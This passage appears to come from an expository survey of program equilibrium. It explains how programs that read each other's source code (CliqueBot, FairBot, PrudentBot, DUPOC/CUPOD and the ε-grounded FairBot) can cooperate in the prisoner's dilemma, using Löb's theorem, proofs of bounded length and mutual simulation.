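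*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) points out that Tennenholtz's programs could reach these extra payoffs too if players could choose them at random. Fortnow's own model allows any program, even one that might never stop, but reduces a player's payoff slightly for every step their program takes. This can create an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100, with a tie splitting the money. There is no Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always do better by naming a larger number. In Fortnow's equilibrium, both programs name 1 if they recognise each other, and each player gets almost $50. If one player submits a different program, the other's program computes the number it will name and names the next one up.

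These results assume that both players know all the payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, using devices that reveal it only under certain conditions. The choice of a device can itself reveal information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be at player 1's home, at player 2's home, or at a third place, and the players must meet there to dig it up. Each knows only whether it is at their own home. Without communicating, they can succeed at most two times in three. But suppose each player chooses a "stubborn" device if the treasure is at their home and a "flexible" one otherwise. A stubborn device stays home. A flexible device goes to the opponent's home if the opponent's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. The players then always meet at the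 treasure, because each player's choice of device reveals whether the treasure is at their home.

### Recognition without prediction

If CliqueBot's opponent has source code identical to its own, CliqueBot's programmer can be sure that the opponent will cooperate. CliqueBot defects against all other programs without working out what they would have done. Howard says of his own version that players who recognise each other's programs can't necessarily forecast each other's moves. Recognition is enough for CliqueBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues note is unexploitable because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate back.

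But CliqueBot also defects against programs that would have cooperated with it. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, but Bob adds a comment with his name. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 0 instead of 2. Howard foresaw populations of almost identical programs that cooperate only within their own type. His program, written in BASIC, would defect against McAfee's version in the notation of mathematical logic.

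One remedy would be to compare what the programs do instead of how they are written, but van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. Another remedy would be to give each program a list of program texts to cooperate with. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers would still have to anticipate each other's programs, and each would have to check that the listed programs cooperate in return.

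Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that a program uses to play the prisoner's dilemma, so that the rest can differ. But the reader then has to predict what the rest of the code will do, to be sure that the opponent will use that subroutine and act on its result. Other programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate, or if a simulation of it cooperates, and they tolerate many differences in wording. CliqueBot still defects against them because their text differs from its own.

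### Has the game been changed?

Some theorists would say that none of this solves the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore for the view that a true prisoner's dilemma poses no solvable problem of cooperation, because mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium. On this view, if cooperation has become an equilibrium, the players must be playing a different game. For example, when players can choose only CliqueBot or DefectBot, both get 2 if both choose CliqueBot and 0 otherwise, so neither is tempted to betray the other.

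The players can now commit themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob merely tell each other that they intend to follow CliqueBot's rule, and then choose their actions. Once Bob is convinced that Alice will cooperate, he can get 3 instead of 2 by breaking his word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if there is a benefit in ignoring it. In the program game, Bob has no further move after he submits his program, so he can't take advantage of Alice's cooperation. The rules of the game guarantee authenticity and persistence. Without those guarantees, Bob could show Alice CliqueBot and run DefectBot.

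The reply is that many people and organisations do act through something that binds them and that others can read. The players of a program game are choosing an agent to act for them, and according to the entry, conditional strategies are more convincing when seen this way. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a couple who hire lawyers for their divorce. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the lawyers know each other's types, there is an equilibrium in which both spouses hire flexible lawyers, but also one in which both hire tough lawyers.

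A contract resembles CliqueBot even more closely, since it takes effect only if both parties sign the same text. Critch and colleagues add the examples of company bylaws and software that trades on its owner's behalf. The objection therefore holds against any claim that program equilibrium makes cooperation rational in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it is much weaker when the players can bind themselves through visible code.

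A second objection is that two identical programs are effectively one individual, so no real game takes place between them. Howard replies that the programs could differ in everything except how they play the prisoner's dilemma. They needn't share even that part, because each only needs to identify the other correctly. He describes two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other, although neither recognises a copy of itself.

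### Choosing among the equilibria

The folk theorem identifies which deals can be stable, but it doesn't predict which one the players will reach. In the trust game, Alice and Bob could agree that she will trust his robot and that it will always cooperate, which gives each of them $20,000. They could also agree that the robot will cooperate only five times in six, in which case Alice breaks even on average and Bob gets about $33,000. Both deals are stable, as are all the deals between them and the equilibrium in which Alice walks away.

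Players who want the same deal still have to submit the same text. Suppose Alice submits CliqueBot without a comment and Bob submits it with one. Their programs defect, and either player could gain by switching to the other's version. But if both switch, the texts still don't match. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts. Without talking, the two are unlikely to sign the same one, but even a non-binding conversation makes it fairly likely that they will. Kalai and colleagues also suggest restricting the available devices to those that lead to efficient or fair outcomes, which would require someone to decide what counts as fair before the players choose.

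## Can one program prove what another will do?

Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if such a proof exists. Bob can add a comment with his name, or write his program in another language, without changing what it does, so the small differences in wording that make two CliqueBots defect do no harm. But it's far from obvious what these two programs will do, because each needs a proof about the other.

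### Proofs about programs

A formal proof is a text in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are about whole numbers, but every program and proof can be encoded as a number. A statement such as "program p returns C when it receives the text of program q" then becomes a statement about numbers, which Peano arithmetic may be able to prove.

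A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true, so a proof in a sound system that a program returns C guarantees that it does. When a program stops and returns C, Peano arithmetic can always prove it, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. But a statement that some search will never find anything can be true without having a proof.

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it:

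```
def fairbot(opponent_source):
    if provable("opponent cooperates with fairbot"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here `provable` means that a proof of any length exists in Peano arithmetic. No real computer could run this program, because an unlimited search never ends if no proof exists. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore treats FairBot as a formula of arithmetic, which counts as cooperating if true and as defecting if false.

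FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, whose code makes it easy to prove that it cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, because a sound proof system can't prove that DefectBot cooperates. Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable, because FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and a sound system proves only true statements.

### Löb's theorem

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both cooperate. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. FairBot's rule alone seems to allow mutual defection too, because each copy cooperates if there is a proof that the other will and defects otherwise.

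The notation □P means that Peano arithmetic can prove P. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "□P → P" only if it can also prove P. Yet anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes "□P → P" for every P.

The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself, which logicians can construct with the diagonal lemma:

1. Let Ψ be equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P", or in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).
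2. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then □Ψ → P is provable as well. A proof of Ψ can also be checked, so □Ψ is provable. Together these give a proof of P. Hence □Ψ → □P.
3. We assumed that □P → P. Hence □Ψ → P.
4. This is exactly what Ψ says, so we have proved Ψ.
5. Because Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true and provable. By step 3, P follows.

Peano arithmetic can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so it proves P. Critch and colleagues retell the logician Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Löb's theorem implies that a patient who reasons like Peano arithmetic and knows this about the cure will come to believe in it and recover.

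Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". From FairBot's code, Peano arithmetic can prove that if P is provable, FairBot will cooperate. This is □P → P, so P is provable by Löb's theorem, and both copies cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof, in an unpublished draft.

The argument also works when the programs aren't identical. Suppose Alice and Bob write FairBot differently. Let A be "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". Their code implies □B → A and □A → B. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both cooperate.

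The same reasoning does not show that they both defect. For that, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that if FairBot's defection is provable, FairBot defects. But FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and a proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then "□P → P" means that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. If Peano arithmetic could prove this, Löb's theorem would give a proof of 0 = 1, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

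### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and spread the virus, which could mutate and make them much sicker. The payoffs can form a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating. But nobody thinks the person should spread the virus to repay it. The case would be different if the virus could predict the person's choice and respond to it.

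Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot tests whether its opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates with everyone, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3 points.

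When PrudentBot plays against FairBot, it needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if Peano arithmetic proved that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic already proves that DefectBot defects, so it would then be inconsistent. PA+1 can assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this itself. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy.

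Once FairBot has passed the DefectBot test, PrudentBot treats it as another FairBot would. Peano arithmetic can verify that the required PA+1 proof exists, because that proof is a finite text. Peano arithmetic can therefore also prove that each program will cooperate if the other's cooperation is provable, and Löb's theorem again leads to mutual cooperation. The same argument works for two PrudentBots. The table shows the payoffs.

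| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| PrudentBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, and so do two PrudentBots. Neither program can be exploited, so a player facing one can never get 3, and switching to a different program can't improve on the 2 they already get.

PrudentBot also has to check how its opponent treats another program. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that decide only by what is provable about their opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler programs. If such a program ignores how its opponent treats others and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

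Even PrudentBot doesn't always do best. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet TrollBot in practice, but they found no satisfactory definition of optimality that excludes such opponents.

### Proofs with a length limit

No computer can run FairBot, so its behaviour might have had little to do with real programs. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where several of these researchers worked, some readers objected to the infinite methods and worried that some results wouldn't carry over to finite computations. Critch (2019) answered the objection for the central case with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust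 Cooperation Criterion*.

Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters. In a simple form, the bounded theorem says:

If the system proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some number, then there is a number k₂ such that it proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

The limit inside the box can also grow much more slowly than k, as long as it eventually exceeds some multiple of the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of characters needed to write k down.

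The system proves "for every k above k₂, p[k]" once, with a proof of some fixed length. Proving p[k] for a particular k then takes only a few more lines that mention k. Suppose the general proof takes a million characters. When k is two million, the proof of p[k] is only slightly longer than a million characters, so a program with a budget of k can find it. When k is a thousand, this proof is much too long for the budget.

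Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to two programs, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). In simplified form, with a number in place of k, they look like this:

```
def dupoc(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, opponent_source, "opponent cooperates with dupoc"):
        return "C"
    return "D"

def cupod(opponent_source):
    if proof_search(k, opponent_source, "opponent defects against cupod"):
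        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The function `proof_search` checks, in alphabetical order, whether each text of up to k characters is a proof of the statement in quotation marks. There are finitely many such texts, so both programs always stop. DUPOC is a version of FairBot that can run in principle, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is. CUPOD never exploits its opponent, because it defects only if it has proved that its opponent will defect.

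The budget matters even against DefectBot. CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot when k = 10 but defects when k = 10⁹. A billion characters is about 200,000 pages, and Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate would need far fewer to write out by hand the proof that DefectBot defects.

### Two DUPOCs and two CUPODs

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs with a large budget would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that both would defect. Most of them reasoned that DUPOC would have to prove that DUPOC proves that DUPOC proves, and so on without end. They thought no finite proof could contain this endless chain, so the search would fail and each program would defect by default. The same reasoning suggests that two CUPODs will cooperate.

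Two copies of DUPOC with large budgets cooperate, and two copies of CUPOD with large budgets defect, so both guesses are wrong. Let p[k] be the statement "DUPOC with budget k cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. The proof system can verify this implication from the code. By the bounded theorem, p[k] is then provable for every large enough k, with a proof that fits into the budget, so both DUPOCs find it and cooperate. The same steps work for CUPOD if p[k] is instead "CUPOD with budget k defects against its copy".

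The proof avoids the students' regress because it doesn't have to follow each program's search through every level. The only fact it uses about the search is that a short enough proof of cooperation would cause DUPOC to cooperate. The rest of the proof relies on the self-referring sentence Ψ.

The usual guesses, that two DUPOCs defect and two CUPODs cooperate, are right when the budget is tiny. At k = 10, neither program can prove anything about its opponent. With a large enough budget, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. Two CUPODs cooperate only when they can't work out what the other will do, even though CUPOD seems the more generous program because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt.

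Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may be cooperating only because they don't understand each other well enough to foresee a betrayal. If they open their records to each other, each may find good reason to expect the other to defect, and both would defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that such organisations change their policies before they become transparent. Two organisations with DUPOC-like policies could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement wouldn't be an enforceable contract, but each side's policy would make it cooperate once it believed the prediction. Applying the theorem to organisations is an analogy, because the theorem requires rules precise enough for formal proof, which few organisations have.

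The theorem also covers programs that randomise. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two copies with large budgets meet, each cooperates with probability at least q, so both cooperate with probability at least 2q - 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 80%, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

### Proving what would follow from an act

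DUPOC searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe another program, CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. The bounded theorem shows that two CIMCICs cooperate when k is large, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

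An online post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, uses a similar pair to show how cooperation can come about without Löb's theorem. With no length limits, it goes like this:

1. Suppose CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot. Then CIMCIC has found a proof that its cooperation implies FairBot's. Anyone can check that proof, so it is provable that CIMCIC has one, and hence that CIMCIC cooperates.
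2. FairBot cooperates if CIMCIC's cooperation is provable, so FairBot cooperates.
3. These two steps prove that CIMCIC's cooperation implies FairBot's. CIMCIC therefore cooperates, and so does FairBot.

The post's writer later added that the constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than they first seemed. The constructions still show that cooperation needn't depend on a sentence as strange as Ψ.

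"Implies" has a special meaning in these programs that can mislead experts. DIMCID, for example, defects if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues posed its behaviour against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this answer is wrong and that DIMCID, given a large enough budget, defects against every opponent.

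In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. A short proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended, in a few lines, to a proof that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects. DIMCID defects when it finds such a proof. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and the bounded theorem implies that it does. The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent would have done. DIMCID defects against CooperateBot and gets 3 because it finds a proof that if it cooperates, CooperateBot defects, even though CooperateBot always cooperates.

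### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate if they met with the same large budget, but couldn't prove it. The two programs are nearly mirror images, with C and D exchanged, and perfect mirror images would have to choose opposite acts. But the proof checker inside them stays the same when C and D change places, and proving things about one letter might be easier than about the other.

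Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by specifying a proof system in which the two acts are exactly symmetrical. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to design the system's names for programs so that this exchange turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's.

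DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Exchanging the symbols turns either proof into the other, so the two searches succeed or fail together:

- If both searches succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. But then DUPOC has proved that CUPOD cooperates, which is false, and a sound system can't prove it.
- If both searches fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

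Only the second case is possible, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets -1. This holds for every budget, even tiny ones. The argument depends on the proof system treating the two letters symmetrically, because otherwise one search might succeed while the other failed.

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote theirs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a mathematical proof. The work contains about 159,000 lines of code and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. About 96,000 of the lines show that the proof system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer; earlier work had assumed this. Lean checks the proofs, but anyone checking the results still has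 to trust an existing library of logic and confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

### Why some pairings remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues paired 12 programs in all 78 possible ways, including each program with a copy of itself. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs. In the other nine, a program has to prove that another program's search fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within the budget.

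A search with budget k fails if none of the finitely many texts of up to k symbols is the proof it needs. The proof system can always establish this by going through them all, but that proof would be astronomically long. There may be a shorter one, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it can't always fit into k symbols. Their argument uses a program that they call AntiBot:

```
def AntiBot_k(opp_source):
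    if proof_search(k, my_source, "AntiBot_k defects against AntiBot_k"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Consider AntiBot playing against its own copy:

1. Suppose the search succeeds. Then AntiBot cooperates, although a sound system has proved that it defects. This is impossible, so the search fails.
2. Because the search fails, AntiBot defects. The statement it was looking for is therefore true, but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.
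3. Now suppose that whenever a search with budget k fails, there is a proof of at most k symbols that the program takes its fallback act. For AntiBot, that would be a proof that it defects, which step 2 has just ruled out.

So the assumption in step 3 is false. AntiBot is an ordinary program that always defects. A reader with a large enough budget can prove this, but AntiBot's own budget is too small for that proof, however large k is.

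A program called CupodTrollBot searches for a proof, up to k symbols long, that its opponent's source code is exactly CUPOD's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC isn't CUPOD, so when the two meet, the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove, within k symbols, that this search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects against a program that cooperates with it.

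Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof short enough for DUPOC to find would settle an open problem in logic. For any number n, the proof system can prove that it has no contradiction of up to n symbols. Logicians know that this proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε above 0, but they don't know whether about n symbols are enough. If DUPOC could find its proof, about n symbols would be enough.

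Bob could avoid the problem by having CupodTrollBot compare its opponent's text with CUPOD's, character by character. DUPOC could then prove what CupodTrollBot does by following the comparison. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within its budget, so it gives programmers a reason to write code that is easy to analyse.

PrudentBot has the same difficulty because its DefectBot test requires a proof that another program's search fails. Barasz and colleagues used PA+1 for this proof, but a stronger system doesn't remove the problem once proofs have a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues built a PrudentBot that uses the same budget for both tests. If short proofs of failed searches don't exist, it defects against all 14 programs they considered, including its own copy. If such proofs do exist, it cooperates with its copy, DUPOC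 and CIMCIC. Barasz and colleagues expected finite versions of their programs to work with suitable parameters, and a much larger budget for the DefectBot test might be enough.

### What a proof assumes

A proof addresses one of the four conditions for predicting an agent with certainty, which is that the reader can work out what the code does. It doesn't show that the code is authentic, that nobody will change it, or that the reader has the right inputs. In the earlier example, Alice was 95% sure of each condition, and trusting Bob's robot would have lost her about $2,300 on average. If a checked proof makes her certain of her analysis, her probability that the robot cooperates rises to 0.95³, or about 86%. Trusting it would then gain her about $2,900 on average, but she could still lose her $100,000.

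A proof also covers only the inputs specified in it. When DUPOC proves that its opponent cooperates, the proof applies only to an opponent that receives DUPOC's exact text. If Alice then changes her program, she needs a new proof. She would do better to look for a proof that Bob's robot repays her whatever else it receives. Even then, the proof would show only that the program issues the instruction to pay, not that the bank carries it out.

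Soundness is an assumption too, but two programs can cooperate even when it fails. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1, and the other uses Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but Löb's argument still works because it needs only what they have in common. However, the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1. The opponent will defect, but FairBot can use the false axiom to derive that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates and gets -1.

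A failed search shows only that no proof exists within the budget. DUPOC then defects and CUPOD cooperates, but their programmers chose these responses. A failed search might be evidence that the other program will defect if cooperative programmers usually write code that is easy to verify, but judging that requires knowledge of the programmers as well as the code.

Finally, the reader needs time to search for a proof. Python has 100 printable characters, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters, and an alphabetical search would never get through them. Checking a proof takes time roughly proportional to its length. Critch and colleagues note that if both DUPOCs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Real theorem-proving software searches far more selectively, and in 2022 the researchers conjectured that two DUPOCs using such methods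 could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

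## Can one program simulate another instead?

A program that has its opponent's source code can simply run it instead of searching for a proof about it. The simplest way to use this is to run the opponent on one's own text and copy the result:

```
def copycat(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

Simulating the other program works well if only one side does it. Suppose Alice submits the copycat and Bob submits a program that doesn't run hers. The copycat does whatever Bob's program does, so Bob gets 2 if his program cooperates and 0 if it defects. He therefore has a good reason to cooperate.

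If two copycats simulate each other, however, they start an endless chain of runs, each waiting for the next to return. The code is equally consistent with every run returning C and with every run returning D.

### Cooperating occasionally without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gave the chain a way to end. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. This is the ε-grounded FairBot, shown here with ε = 0.05:

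```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent_source):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

The function `random` returns a number between 0 and 1. When two of these programs meet, each run in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating without starting another run. The chain therefore has exactly n runs with probability 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05, and its average length is 1/ε, or 20 runs. It exceeds 100 runs about 0.6% of the time, and it ends with probability 1. The last run returns C and each earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

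To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits the grounded FairBot and Alice's program cooperates with it with probability p. Bob's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 - ε)p. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, Bob's cooperation is worth 3 to Alice, and her own costs her 1, so she gets

3(ε + (1 - ε)p) - p = 3ε + (2 - 3ε)p

Alice's expected payoff increases with p, her probability of cooperating, whenever ε is below 2/3, so she does best to cooperate every time. With ε = 0.05, she gets 2 on average if she always cooperates and 0.15 if she always defects. The two players can choose different values of ε. One of them can even submit the plain copycat, because the other's program will eventually end the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.05, this takes about 40 runs on average.

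Unlike DUPOC, the grounded FairBot isn't unexploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Payoff to DefectBot | Payoff to grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | -0.05 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | -0.01 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The run that ends the chain corresponds to the first round. In any two-player game, the same method turns a strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program, and the program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how much an opponent can exploit it.

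Like tit for tat, the grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld was less sure than PrudentBot's designers that this is a mistake. Suppose Bob tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. If Alice's program defects against CooperateBot, it gets 3 from CooperateBot and at most 0 from the other program, an average of at most 1.5. If it cooperates with both, it gets 2. Bob would need a longer list of programs to stop Alice from exploiting the second one, but the example shows that a strategic opponent may have a reason to submit CooperateBot. Oesterheld would try to exploit a CooperateBot submitted by a careless opponent.

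### When a simulator meets a prover

Players who write their programs independently may not choose the same approach. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the grounded FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other, at least when DUPOC has no limit on proof length. The proof uses Löb's theorem:

1. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates.
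2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. So if the grounded FairBot's cooperation is provable, it cooperates. By Löb's theorem, its cooperation is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Step 2, which also holds for CIMCIC, is exactly that statement, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here.

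PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only 95% of the time. Oesterheld therefore makes a small change to PrudentBot, so that it requires an opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least a certain probability. The two programs cooperate if this threshold is 95% or lower; otherwise, PrudentBot defects.

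The grounded FairBot, DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot with a low enough threshold can be paired in any combination, and each pair is a program equilibrium. This is good evidence that cooperation doesn't depend on the players agreeing on a method, but running a pairing can still take a lot of computation. For example, the grounded FairBot has to run DUPOC's whole proof search to simulate it.

### Three or more players

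With three players, each program has to watch two others. If it simulates both of them 95% of the time, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, so the number of runs usually grows without end. Let f be the probability that all the runs started by one program eventually finish. Either the program stops at once, or both of its simulations have to finish, so

f = ε + (1 - ε)f²

The smaller solution, ε/(1 - ε), is the right one when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.05, the programs finish only about 5% of the time.

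In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Suppose every program can read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and that it begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.03. With ε = 0.05, two numbers come before the first one below ε, so each program acts as if two rounds of a repeated game had already taken place. To find out what happened in those rounds, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened lists:

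- Without its first two numbers, the list starts with 0.03. Each program makes its opening move without simulating anyone. This is round one.
- Without its first number, the list starts with 0.31. Each program reconstructs round one and responds to it. This is round two.

The program then makes its real move, which is round three. It has the full history, so it can follow strategies that the grounded FairBot can't, such as defecting forever once anyone has defected. The same simulations recur, and a program that reruns them each time has an infinite expected running time when ε is small. If it stores each result, it needs only three simulations per round.

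With this method, the players can reach any payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem that give each player strictly more than their threat point. They can also use the shared list to choose at random who gets the better side of a deal, which Tennenholtz's programs can't do. A program could still use private random numbers to hide a deviation. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program's output depends on them, so Cooper and colleagues have the simulation report whether the program reads them at all. The other players can then punish any program that does.

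The players also have to agree on the list and on ε. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld accepted that this is a disadvantage compared with the original grounded FairBot, which doesn't need such an agreement. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still stop but no longer exactly reproduce a repeated game.

### Simulation without shared random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to supply its own to the programs it simulates. Its simulations then show what those programs might do, but not necessarily what they will do this time, and two programs may get different results.

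Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with three pirates sharing out gold. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, and those who stayed loyal get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9 whatever the third pirate does. But one lawyer achieves nothing if someone runs off, so the other two pirates have to hire lawyers at the same time to punish a thief.

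Suppose the first pirate's program steals three times in four, depending on a random number. Each of the other programs sees a theft in its simulation with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. Both therefore hire lawyers 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 9. In the remaining 7/16, the first pirate gets 14 from stealing and 10 from cooperating, which averages 13. Altogether this comes to

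9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

which is better than the 10 from honest cooperation. The other pirates could respond to a theft by stealing too, but then the first pirate would still get about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs have no equilibrium in which all three pirates cooperate every time. They call a program simulation-based if it uses the others' code only by running it, and only on input programs that are either players in the game or simulation-based themselves. Without the restriction on inputs, a program could learn about its opponent's text indirectly, by running the opponent against programs that compare texts. They also exclude programs that use non-termination as a threat.

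The proof uses the length of the longest chain of simulations that each program starts, which is random. If a program misbehaves only when its chain has at least n steps, another program can detect this only if its own chain is longer than n. Let t be the largest number that the first pirate's chain reaches at least 3/4 of the time, and suppose the first pirate steals whenever its chain reaches t. The second pirate can deter this only if its own chain reaches t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But then the second pirate can steal whenever its chain reaches t + 1. The first pirate could deter that only if its chain reached t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.

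The difficulty disappears in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma used here. In these games, it matters how often each player is punished, but not whether the punishments coincide. Simulation can therefore reach any payoffs that the players can get by randomising independently, provided each player gets more than their threat point.

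### When only one side can look, and has to pay

So far, both sides could read each other's code for free. Often only one side can, and doing so takes time or money. Kovařík and colleagues analysed this case in 2023. The side that can read the code may pay a price c to learn the agent's action in advance and play the best reply. The agent can't tell whether the other side has paid.

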